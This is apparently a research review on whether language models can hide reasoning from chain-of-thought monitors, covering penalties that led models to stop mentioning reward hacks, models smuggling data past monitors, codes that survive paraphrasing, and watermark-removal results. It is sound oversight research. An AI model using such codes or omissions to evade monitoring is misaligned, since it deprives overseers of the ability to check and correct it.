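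The limit applies only to the models, codes and training budgets in the study. The strongest commercial models were only prompted, which was the weakest of the three methods. Reinforcement learning was limited to two Qwen models, and most of the fine-tuned models were small. Where models differed on the packing task, the more capable one succeeded. This was GPT-5.5 under prompting and the larger Qwen model when only the final result was rewarded. The study therefore gives little reason to expect a frontier model to fail after the same training. An easier code that works in any text might also exist, although the researchers think this unlikely because the models had a chance to invent one and did not.

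OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of a newer model using prompts. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to secretly solve a difficult mathematics problem while it worked on a programming task, and to hide the numerical answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems for which Astra normally needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that it could not solve them without writing out intermediate steps in some form.

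Astra solved these problems, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions and was looking for unrelated mathematics detected the work every time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not evade the monitor either, and it almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve when given them alone. OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot hide reasoning that a task requires. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the card, calls this claim unjustified. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Astra failed to do this when prompted on these problems. OpenAI did not train Astra to hide its reasoning, and several of the models in the study by Schulz and colleagues could do so only after such training.

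Astra is much better than its predecessors at controlling what its reasoning text looks like. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. In one case, Astra was asked for the name of an official and told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer. The description probably contained nothing about the answer, even though it looks like steganographic reasoning, because a model can recall a name without written steps.

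A model with better control can still be worse at hiding information. In a test where Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both smuggled confidential figures out in a document, Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol disguised them more carefully. Monitors that saw only the models' actions therefore caught Astra more often. OpenAI attributes the difference to Astra having less skill at hiding the figures, not less intent.

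Anthropic's models show a similar increase in control. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among Anthropic's most capable models at controlling its reasoning text and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Neither ability requires computing inside innocuous text, because a model can omit incriminating steps that it does not need to write down.

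Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out steps. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI includes in its card, estimated how long a competition mathematics problem can take a person before a model that writes no steps fails more than half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can do more without writing has less need for steganographic reasoning. It could finish more of a calculation before writing anything and then hide only the result, which is a form of messaging that models can already do.

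## Does hidden reasoning arise in ordinary training and deployed models?

Developers don't set out to teach models to hide their reasoning. Schulz and colleagues found that even models deliberately trained to compute inside innocuous text learned to do so slowly or not at all. But developers can accidentally create a similar incentive by penalizing a model for writing out a step that helps it reach a rewarded answer.

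### How a penalty on reasoning can backfire

Suppose a model in training has to write a program that passes a set of tests. An honest attempt earns 0.4 points on average. The model can also write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected results, which earns a full point. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. The model usually discusses the shortcut in its reasoning, so the developer subtracts 0.7 points whenever the reasoning mentions it.

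| What the model does | Reward for the result | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes taking the shortcut openly earn less reward than honest work, as the developer intended, but taking it without mentioning it still earns the most, however large the penalty is.

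The result of training then depends on whether the model needs to write the step down. If it can work out the shortcut internally, it can leave the step out. If it can't, leaving the step out loses the reward, and the best option is to write it in a form that avoids the penalty. But training can only reinforce what a model happens to try, and a model is much more likely to leave the step out by chance than to come up with a working code for it.

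Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues mention several ordinary reasons developers might apply such penalties, including customers who see the reasoning, regulators, and naive attempts to prevent bad behaviour by keeping the model from writing about it. Earlier research had shown that a model penalized for mentioning a reward hack could stop mentioning it but continue to use it. That research had not established whether the reasoning had moved into latent computation or into a code within the text.

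### Substitutes for forbidden words

To find out, Skaf and colleagues trained small models with a reward of the form

reward = task reward − penalty for forbidden strings in the reasoning.

In one task, a model with 3 billion parameters multiplied two numbers. When the researchers penalized the asterisk, it wrote "times" instead. When they also penalized "times" and several other terms, it switched to a raised dot. After they penalized about 70 alternatives, it used a character that looks almost the same as an asterisk.

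In another task, the model had to track which side of a coin was up through a series of flips. When "heads" and "tails" were forbidden, it learned to write "R" and "L" instead, and in other runs it learned other pairs of letters. Unlike "times", these letters have no prior connection with what they stand for.

The researchers then checked whether the model used the letters. They wrote the start of its reasoning themselves and let it continue. Accuracy was 98% when they supplied only the label of the first flip, but 56% when they always added "R" and 55% when they always added "L". A fixed letter should be correct in about half the problems. In the other half, a model that relies on the letter will get every later state reversed, so it should score about 50% overall. The scores suggest that the model recovered from a wrong letter only about one time in eight.

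The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about what characters in short stories believed, and penalized it for using certain characters' names in its reasoning. The model began using substitutes such as nicknames, and almost immediately did the same for names that had not appeared in training and so had never been penalized. Its score fell at first as the names disappeared, then recovered as the substitutes spread. This suggests the model needed some way to refer to the characters, although the researchers tested the effect of changing a substitute only in the coin task.

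These experiments show that penalties can lead a model to develop a working code that nobody gave it. But the monitor only searched for listed strings, and a person would soon see that "R" meant heads, so this is encoded reasoning. The researchers also made the result more likely by introducing the penalties only after the model could do the task. In the coin and multiplication tasks, they penalized very short responses too, which kept the model from avoiding the other penalties by writing almost nothing. Even so, only one of the three main coin runs learned a code within six hours.

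Mathew and colleagues reported in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024) that a badly designed reward could lead models to pass information covertly to other models despite an overseer. Skaf and colleagues cite this as a precedent but distinguish it from their own work because it concerns steganographic messaging, in which one model informs another.

### An accidental penalty at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2%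 to 36.4%.

In a comparable run after Google stopped making the reasoning visible, such mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

The 61% drop is in vocabulary, and it makes the change look larger than it was. The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features that accompany them did, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. The model was therefore still mentioning most of its hacks, but in fewer or different words.

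None of this shows a hidden code, because the figures record only what disappeared from the text. Substitutes could have replaced some of the missing vocabulary, but to establish that, Google would have had to decode the reasoning, or change its wording and see whether the hacks failed, as Skaf and colleagues did with the coin flips. The simpler explanation is that the model left the information out. Deciding to return a test's expected result takes few steps, so a model can probably do it without writing the decision down.

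In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

### What deployed models leave out

Models also omit information from their reasoning when there is no known penalty for including it. In 2025, Anthropic added hints about the answers to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning often didn't mention using it.

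More recent tests compare the reasoning with the model's activations. One method trains a model to describe activations in words and a second model to reconstruct them from that description. A better reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activations, but not necessarily that it is accurate. The Decoder reports that Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 in a staged scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds. Its reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations did. Using a similar method, Anthropic found that in about 29% of test sessions, Claude Mythos Preview internally represented that it was being evaluated but didn't write this.

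Noticing a test doesn't take a long chain of reasoning, so the model didn't need to write down its suspicion, and a monitor could not have found it by decoding the text.

Models may omit reasoning from their text more often as they become able to do more without writing it out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) reports that models' performance without written reasoning improves when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture have the same effect.

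### Strange wording in o3 and other models

Some deployed models have written reasoning that resembles a code. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "vantage", "overshadow" and "illusions" in its reasoning where they made little sense, sometimes several in a row.

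Odd words in a model's reasoning may carry a private meaning, or they may be a harmless habit. Reinforcement learning strengthens everything the model wrote on the way to a correct answer, including words that contributed nothing. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to test whether the answer depends on the words.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) studied 14 models. Many of them drifted into text that neither people nor other models could follow, especially on harder questions, and then gave a readable answer. Accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful. But across repeated attempts at the same question, legibility did not correlate with accuracy. Removing text can also lower accuracy by leaving less room for latent computation and by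 giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

At most, this is encoded reasoning, since a monitor can see that the text is strange.

### How well models control their reasoning text

A model needs some control over its wording to hide information on purpose. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (Chen et al., March 2026) measured this control by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word or write in another language. The models mostly failed, although they readily followed such instructions in their final answers. Larger models had more control over their reasoning.

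These results are less reassuring than they appear, because much of the failure comes from the first word. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that Qwen3-32B starts its reasoning with "Okay" with a probability of 99.89%. An instruction to write differently lowers this only to 99.40%. A model told to write in capitals therefore fails immediately, and may then continue in the style it has started.

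When Van Deventer and colleagues prevented Qwen3-32B from opening with "Okay" or "Alright", its average compliance rose from 7.8% to 25.4%. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised it to 49.0%. The same two changes raised the compliance of OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model, from 2.9% to 37.4%. The researchers think current tests may understate how much models can control their later reasoning, since a model can hide or distort information without changing its usual opening.

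Changing the opening mainly helped models add something to the text or change its style. It helped much less with leaving out a specified word, which is closer to what a model does when it conceals a step. In a physics test across twelve models, those better at avoiding words tended to reveal less of how they had solved the problem (correlations of −0.55 and −0.37), while those better at adding text or changing its style tended to reveal more (0.29 to 0.74). With only twelve models and noisy scores, these correlations are weak evidence, but they are a reason to score the two abilities separately.

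Some newer models have far more control, as the GPT-6 Astra results in the previous section showed. Cheng points out that, as of October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored higher than any later model, and that nobody knew how it would score when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

Ordinary training may also unintentionally increase models' control over their reasoning. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both do this. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Learning about monitoring may also lead models to hide their reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels in which models trained on documents about monitoring began to obscure their reasoning. Models with more control were more likely to do so.

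Even so, control over wording does not show that a model can compute inside innocuous text.

### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Anthropic has tested more directly whether its models' reasoning contains a code. The idea is that paraphrasing should damage a code in the exact wording but preserve reasoning that works through its ordinary meaning. The test has four steps:

1. Collect reasoning that a finished model wrote for problems it solved correctly.
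2. Have another model paraphrase all of it.
3. Take two copies of the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not had the later training in reasoning. Fine-tune one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies new problems and compare their accuracy.

In the last step, each copy writes its own reasoning and nobody rewrites it. If the finished model relied on a code, the copy trained on the originals could learn the code too. The other copy would have been trained only on a damaged version of the code, so it should do worse.

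In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paraphrase 10,000 pieces of its reasoning about mathematics. The copies trained on the original and paraphrased reasoning had almost the same accuracy on 1,500 answers to problems from the MATH benchmark. Copies trained to write no reasoning, or to count to 3,000 instead, did poorly. The reasoning therefore did more than give the model extra room for latent computation.

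Paraphrasing might leave part of a code intact, so a small gap could conceal a larger contribution. A rough correction is

contribution of the code ≈ gap in accuracy / share of the code destroyed.

The gap was about 1.4 percentage points. If the paraphrases destroyed only a fifth of any hidden code, that code could have contributed about 7 points, compared with more than 50 from the reasoning as a whole. The researcher who proposed this estimate called it a rough sketch. The contributions may not simply add up, because a small part of the reasoning might account for most of the benefit.

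Anthropic repeated the test for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the card, gives accuracies of about 86.4% and 86.6% for the two copies, and 16.3% for a copy trained on empty reasoning. Anthropic concluded that people could understand most of the information in the model's reasoning. The 0.2-point difference is well within chance. If Anthropic again used 1,500 answers per copy, chance could also have hidden a real gap of about 2.5 points. Under the same assumption about the paraphrases, a code could then have contributed up to about 12 of the 70 points that the reasoning added.

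#### Why a gap might not mean a code

Paraphrasing can make reasoning worse even when there is no code to remove, so a larger gap would not have proved that there was one. One of the 2025 paraphrases changed a remark that an approach was too complicated into "This is wrong." When Anthropic paraphrased the reasoning in separate chunks, the style became less consistent and accuracy fell slightly.

In another experiment, the researchers deleted 20% of the words at random and trained a weaker base model on what was left. Its accuracy fell sharply, and by about the same amount for original and paraphrased text. If the drop had come from damaging a code in the original wording, deleting words from the originals should have done more harm than deleting them from the paraphrases.

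#### Why equal scores might not rule one out

Equal scores can also mislead, because a paraphraser can preserve a code. Suppose a model writes a numbered list when an intermediate result is even and a bulleted list when it is odd. If the paraphraser always swaps the two kinds of list, the code survives with its symbols exchanged, and a copy trained on the paraphrases can learn it just as easily. The paraphraser destroys the code only if it picks the kind of list at random or always uses the same kind. A paraphraser related to the model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, might even recognize a code and preserve it, though this seems unlikely. Rewording also doesn't remove information that a model conveys through its choice of what to say.

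Alternatively, neither copy may learn the code. The finished model could have learned it over a long period of reinforcement learning, and 10,000 examples may be too few to teach it to a base model. Both copies would then learn only the readable part of the reasoning and score the same, even though the finished model also used the code. This is a serious possibility, given how much fine-tuning steganographic reasoning took in the experiments by Schulz and colleagues.

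The test also used mathematics problems, which models can solve by reasoning openly. Developers have little reason to penalize open reasoning on such problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had plenty of room to write, so it was under little pressure to compress its steps into a code. A model that hid its reasoning only when open reasoning was penalized or space was limited would pass this test.

The results are therefore good evidence that these two models did not depend heavily on a code in their wording to solve mathematics problems. They do not rule out such a code on other tasks. A more demanding test would use reasoning from a training run like Google's, which penalized the model for showing its steps, on problems too long to solve without writing the steps down.

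## How much hidden information does paraphrasing remove?

The value of Anthropic's test depends on how much hidden information its paraphrases removed. In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt had already proposed a way to measure this. They hid known messages in text, had a weaker model rewrite it, and estimated how many bits a decoder could still recover. The estimate was usually below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. In later tests with other codes and paraphrasers, more information often survived.

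### A hidden step that helps a model

Roger and Greenblatt first showed that a step hidden in ordinary wording could improve a model's results. In their example, a user asks a political question and the model tries to give the answer the user wants to hear. The user's biography gives a year of birth and says whether the user liked or disliked the president elected when they were a certain age, but it doesn't name a party. The model has to work out the year of the election, recall who won and infer the user's politics.

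GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on 2,000 examples to answer immediately, matched the user's politics 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Another version learned to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a different election, and matched the user's politics 80% of the time. A version trained on randomly chosen openings did no better than the one that answered immediately, so the extra words alone did not help.

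By the definitions of Schulz and colleagues, this is a very small case of steganographic reasoning, with one hidden value that the model never has to update and a fixed list of sentences as the code. That may be why the model learned it from so few examples, although two of the six training runs still failed. It is also unclear whether the model read its opening back, since practice at identifying the election could have improved its latent computation instead. Swapping in the opening for a different election, as Schulz and colleagues later did with their hidden values, would separate these explanations.

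### Encode, paraphrase, decode and score

Models at the time could hide very little on their own, so Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing against codes they had built themselves. Each trial had four steps:

1. Encode: a program answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. Paraphrase: a trusted model rewrites the answer in other words.
3. Decode: a program that knows the code tries to recover the bits from the rewritten answer.
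4. Score: a judge rates the answer before and after the rewriting.

Without the last step, the paraphraser could win by returning a blank page, which removes every hidden bit, and the encoder could win by appending the message as a string of letters. A model in training has a similar constraint, because a code that makes its answers worse would lower its reward.

The researchers tried six codes. Two came from watermarking, which adds a statistical mark to a model's output so that someone with the key can later identify it. For the other four, they instructed a model to put the message in a particular place, such as the opening sentence or an invented name, or to devise its own code.

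These programs had large advantages over a model hiding its own reasoning. They could do long calculations between words, call other models and use secrets agreed in advance. They were also given the message to hide, rather than having to work it out. If paraphrasing defeats programs like these, it should also defeat a model that has to compute, encode and write within its ordinary forward passes. This makes the test conservative, provided people can build codes at least as good as a model's. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that a model might find better codes through long reinforcement learning, by exploiting irregularities of language that people have not noticed.

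The paraphraser must be too weak to decode the hidden message, because otherwise it might reproduce that message in the new wording. In most of the experiments, GPT-3.5 paraphrased answers generated with GPT-4. A weaker model can often paraphrase well because rewording an answer is easier than producing one.

A weak paraphraser becomes a problem when it doesn't understand the text. In a computer program, for example, the order of two commands may be arbitrary or essential. If the paraphraser always keeps the order, the order can carry a hidden bit, but if it swaps commands it doesn't understand, the program may stop working. Roger and Greenblatt expect this problem to grow if the capability gap widens between the most capable models and those that developers can trust as paraphrasers.

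### From recovered messages to bits

Suppose a message has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a share f of the answers. Roger and Greenblatt assume that the rest of the time it gets a random wrong message. The capacity of the whole path, from encoder through paraphraser to decoder, is then

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The two subtracted terms are the uncertainty about the message that remains after decoding. For a 30-bit message that gets through 10% of the time,

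C = 30 − 0.33 − 27.14 ≈ 2.5 bits.

The estimate is about half a bit below 3 bits (a tenth of 30) because the decoder cannot identify which messages arrived intact.

| Message length | Recovered perfectly | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 50% | 14 bits |
| 30 bits | 10% | 2.5 bits |
| 30 bits | 8% | 2 bits |
| 30 bits | 1% | 0.2 bits |
| 4 bits | 71% | 2 bits |

A capacity of two bits per answer can therefore mean that 92% of long messages fail or that 71% of short ones succeed. Two bits is a meaningful amount when a monitor needs to catch a short signal, such as whether to carry out an agreed plan.

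The formula also counts only messages that are recovered in full. If a paraphraser always preserved the first 15 bits and scrambled the other 15, the decoder would almost never recover a complete message, and the estimate would be close to zero instead of 15 bits. Roger and Greenblatt checked whether this mattered by using two other estimates, one of which counts how many bits changed, and their conclusions stayed the same.

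### Results and costs

The researchers used 256 general requests and 254 mathematics problems. Before paraphrasing, some codes carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Paraphrasing brought nearly all of them below two bits. Only the invented names and the codes that the model devised for itself kept more than one bit, and these were among the codes that harmed the answers most. GPT-3.5's answers to the mathematics problems averaged about 750 bytes, so two bits per answer is a little under 3 bits per kilobyte.

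Paraphrasing barely lowered the quality of mathematics answers, but it lowered scores on general questions by 8%. A solution to a mathematics problem depends on a few key steps that a weaker model can restate, while much of the value of a general answer may come from how well it is written. Roger and Greenblatt expect similar losses wherever exact wording matters, as in poetry.

For the mathematics problems, the judge rated only how good the reasoning looked, not whether a model could still use it. Zhou and May (2026) tested this in *Conceptual Steganography* with newer open models. They removed the line stating the final answer and asked the same model to finish from the remaining reasoning. Accuracy with paraphrased reasoning was within about one percentage point of accuracy with the original, while removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 28 to 43 points on mathematics and 20 to 33 on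 science questions.

Paraphrasing adds only modest expense if the paraphraser is a much smaller model. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's answers added about 5% to the cost. The delay was a bigger problem. GPT-3.5 was only about twice as fast as GPT-4, so rewriting made each answer take 50% longer.

### Showing the paraphraser the question

The paraphraser's basic instruction was to keep all the information in the answer, which protects any code that works by adding irrelevant details. For instance, if a chatbot mentions its age before solving an equation, a faithful paraphrase has to mention the age too. In a second version, Roger and Greenblatt therefore also gave the paraphraser the question and had it keep only what was relevant to it. This removed much more hidden information, especially from codes that relied on irrelevant details.

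Because the paraphraser saw the question, it might have written its own answer instead of rewording GPT-4's. To check, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write new reasoning for the mathematics problems, and either attached GPT-4's final answer to that reasoning or gave GPT-3.5 the answer as a hint. Both methods scored lower than paraphrasing with the question, which preserved nearly all of GPT-4's advantage. The paraphraser was therefore passing on GPT-4's ideas.

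Relevance is harder to judge when the hidden string is part of the answer, like the name of a town in a story. Suppose that the decoder and the paraphraser each notice such a string with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through if the decoder notices it and the paraphraser does not, so the capacity is roughly

n × q × (1 − q).

If the decoder and the paraphraser each notice a 30-bit message half the time (q = 0.5), an average of 7.5 bits per answer get through. If each notices it 90% of the time, 2.7 bits still get through. The decoder is looking for messages and gains from each one it finds, while the paraphraser has to catch nearly all of them to block the information.

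Roger and Greenblatt added a judge that penalized suspicious answers, and the penalty fell hardest on the most obvious codes. They then let the encoder check its own answers and replace any suspicious one with a harmless one. The invented names still carried an average of two bits through the paraphraser, with no penalty for suspicion and only a small loss in quality.

### How a low rate adds up

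The Llama 2 answers in the same study had over 600 bits of entropy per kilobyte, so the 3 bits that survived rewriting are about 0.5% of that limit.

This comparison makes paraphrasing look more powerful than the experiments show. The longest messages had only 30 bits, less than 6% of the entropy of an average mathematics answer, so none of the codes came close to using the text's full capacity. Newer models also produce text with less entropy, which lowers the limit. At Mistral v0.3's 0.82 bits per token, the limit is about 205 bits per kilobyte, roughly 70 times the rate that survived paraphrasing. For Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the ratio could be as low as 16.

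Long reasoning can still carry a useful message at the surviving rate. Fifty kilobytes, or about 17 pages, would hold

50 × 3 = 150 bits,

which is enough for an encryption key.

If the operator paraphrases the reasoning only after the model has finished, a later reader gets at most 150 bits of hidden information, but the model has already completed any hidden calculation using the original wording. Roger and Greenblatt therefore suggest dividing long reasoning into stages and paraphrasing each one before the next begins.

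A hidden calculation would then have to survive every handover. If a 30-bit intermediate value survives one handover 10% of the time, it survives two 1% of the time and three 0.1% of the time. A smaller value is more likely to get through. The two-state problem from earlier sections needs only one bit, which a single answer can still carry after paraphrasing.

Hidden information can still add up across stages when the text is rewritten between them. A model that can see all 50 rewritten kilobytes might recover 150 bits from them. If each stage receives only the last rewritten kilobyte, it has about 3 hidden bits to work with, however long the reasoning continues, but it also loses any useful information that kilobyte leaves out.

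### Newer codes and paraphrasers

Some later results agree with the 2023 study. Paraphrasing stopped nearly all the hidden messages in a test by Dimgba and Williams, but their code relied on synonyms, which paraphrasing is particularly likely to change. Researchers have also designed codes to withstand paraphrasing. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (2025) presents one that is meant to survive as long as the text's meaning does not change much.

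Anwar and colleagues compared several kinds of code directly. They trained a model to summarize loan applications and hide one bit, the applicant's nationality, in each summary. The same model then had to approve or reject the loan from the summary alone, and the right decision always matched the nationality. They tested a light paraphraser, with instructions adapted from Anthropic's 2025 test, and a heavy one, told to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure.

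| Where the code was | Correct before rewriting | After light rewriting | After heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first code | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second code | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first code | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second code | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, two codes | 100% | 100% | 95% and 100% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The light paraphraser fully removed only one of the six codes. The heavy one weakened all four codes that were hidden in formatting and wording, but did not erase all of them. The 38% result still contains some information, because a reader who knew that the paraphraser tended to reverse the signal could flip each answer and be right 62% of the time.

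This strengthens the earlier doubts about Anthropic's test, although the light paraphraser was a different model and paraphrased a different kind of text.

Heavier rewriting also did more damage. A model that compared the texts flagged changes to important content in 16% of the heavy paraphrases (12% to 24%, depending on the code) and 3% of the light ones. One paraphrase turned annual expenses into monthly ones, and another turned "12 years" into "a decade and a half". On summaries with no code, heavy rewriting lowered the accuracy of loan decisions only from 69% to 66%. But accuracy on applications that deserved rejection fell from 67% to 59%, because vaguer wording obscured the reasons to reject them.

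A single surviving bit per summary is consistent with the 2023 result, which allowed for up to two bits per answer. Zhou and May found that more can survive. They used certain key phrases to hide messages of about four to six bits in reasoning, then had the same model paraphrase the text. On science questions, a decoder recovered 76% to 90% of the messages perfectly. By the formula above, a 4-bit message recovered 90% of the time counts as 3.1 bits. On mathematics, recovery ranged from 12% to 78% depending on the model.

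Their test helped the code survive paraphrasing, because the paraphraser was only as capable as the sender and some of the phrases had a meaning of their own, which a faithful paraphrase should keep. Signals encoded in the kind of reasoning step used survived even better, but telling the paraphraser which kind to remove cut the rate of perfect recovery by 58 to 72 points.

A sender can also adapt to a paraphraser. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrasing cut recovery of hidden messages from 98.8% to 45% when two agents had already established a code. But three pairs whose messages were paraphrased from the start still learned to communicate, with 75% to 87.5% accuracy. In Roger and Greenblatt's approach, the defender trains the paraphraser last, after the other model's weights are fixed. A developer who used one fixed paraphraser throughout training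 could end up rewarding codes that the paraphraser fails to remove.

### A proof that favours the editor

Someone who wants to erase a watermark has much the same task as a paraphraser, which is to remove a hidden signal without knowing the code. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that an editor can succeed against every watermark if three assumptions hold:

- The editor can tell whether a changed text is still at least as good an answer as the original.
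- The editor can make small random changes, and each has at least some fixed chance of preserving the quality.
- A series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and after enough of them the result no longer depends on the starting text.

The editor makes a random change, keeps it if the text is still good enough, discards it otherwise, and repeats. This is a random walk through all the good answers to the question. After enough steps, the current text is practically a random good answer, chosen without any influence from the secret key. The watermark detector can then flag it only by mistake. If ε is the detector's false-alarm rate and δ is how much the text still depends on the original, the chance that the mark is gone is at least

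(1 − ε)(1 − δ).

When both are 1%, this is 98%. The main theorem guarantees only about half as much, (1 − ε)/2, because it applies the third assumption only to texts of at least typical quality. For example, if the false-alarm rate ε is 10%, the guarantee is 45%.

An editor can remove a watermark without having the key or knowing how the watermark works, and can be much weaker than the model that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 200-token news passages by Llama 2, using a small model that replaced a few words at a time. Before editing, the average scores of three watermarks were 3.5 to 8.2 standard deviations above ordinary text. Afterwards they were 0.7 to 1.6, too low for reliable detection. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original passages to the edited ones. The small model could not have written passages of this quality itself, since GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama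 2's writing to the small model's in all 40 comparisons.

The proof does not apply when a question has only one acceptable answer, worded in one way, because the editor cannot change anything. This exception doesn't help someone hide information, since such an answer has no entropy and so cannot carry a watermark.

### Where the assumptions fail

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether real texts meet these assumptions. They took two answers to the same question, edited one of them between 100 and 1,000 times, and asked other models which answer the edited text came from. If the edits had erased all trace of the original, the models could only have guessed. The first model was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models got the rest right.

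Judging quality was also harder than the proof assumes. On 795 edits that people had rated, the best automatic judge had an F1 score of 77%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Over hundreds of edits, wrongly accepting bad changes ruins the text, and wrongly rejecting good ones leaves it almost unchanged.

Attacks that edited text to remove its watermark succeeded 26% of the time, averaged over three watermarks and seven ways of editing. The rate fell to about 10% when counting only edits that people judged to have kept the text's quality. Repeatedly paraphrasing the whole text removed the watermark 44% to 46% of the time, depending on the watermark, but only 14% to 18% of the time when counting only edits that passed the same quality check.

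Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can connect all good answers. Changing the plot of *Star Wars* into that of *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time would produce a muddled mixture partway through, which the editor would reject, so it would never reach the other story. Larger edits might avoid this, and a much longer series of small edits might eventually erase more of the original. The 10% is a rough estimate because volunteers judged the quality of only a small number of texts.

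The tracing experiment shows that the proof's guarantee does not apply after a realistic number of edits. Finding out whether the watermark is gone after those edits requires a separate measurement. The experiment does not show that a watermark survives for as long as the original is recognizable, since a story can keep its plot after every trace of a bias in its wording has gone.

### From watermarks to hidden reasoning

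In the watermark studies the editor is the attacker, while a paraphraser that rewrites a model's reasoning is the defender. The editor's slow progress in Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments is therefore a bad sign for oversight. Hidden reasoning should still be easier to disrupt than a watermark, because a hidden calculation needs several exact values, each readable soon after the model writes it. A watermark mainly has to convey that a certain model wrote the text, and the detector can collect weak evidence of this from every sentence.

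The defender can also accept clumsier text, because a model's intermediate steps don't have to read well. Paraphrases that human reviewers would reject as essays might still be good enough to reason from. In mathematics and programming, the defender can check this by seeing whether the model still reaches the right answer. These are reasons to expect paraphrasing to work better here than against watermarks, but neither watermark study tested reasoning text.

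The proof applies only partly to reasoning text, because it assumes an editor that has to preserve a text's quality but not its meaning. Such an editor could change an essay's arguments as long as the new essay would earn the same grade. A paraphraser of reasoning text has to keep the facts, the intermediate results and usually the line of argument, or the next stage cannot build on them. If it edited until nothing depended on the original, it would erase the useful reasoning along with the hidden code. Because it has to preserve meaning, even unlimited rewording is not guaranteed to remove a signal in what the text says.

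## What can still be carried by the choice of what to say?

A model solving a geometry problem might place the figure on a coordinate grid or look for similar triangles. If both methods work equally well, the choice between them can carry one hidden bit. A faithful paraphrase preserves that bit, because swapping the methods would change the reasoning. Semantic entropy, the uncertainty in what a text says apart from how it is worded, measures how much hidden information such choices could carry.

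### A ceiling for ideal paraphrasing

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that might coordinate secretly through messages a monitor can read and rewrite. They prove that the hidden information left after ideal paraphrasing cannot exceed the semantic entropy.

Their proof treats writing as two stages. The model first picks a meaning F and then picks a wording for it. An ideal paraphraser reads the meaning, discards the original wording and draws a new wording W′ at random from those that express the same meaning. If M is the hidden message, the argument has three steps:

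1. The new wording depends on the message only through the meaning, because the paraphraser kept nothing else. Someone who reads W′ therefore cannot learn more about M than someone who knows F itself, so I(M;W′) ≤ I(M;F).
2. By the definition of mutual information, I(M;F) = H(F) − H(F|M).
3. The uncertainty H(F|M) cannot be negative, so I(M;W′) ≤ H(F), which is the semantic entropy.

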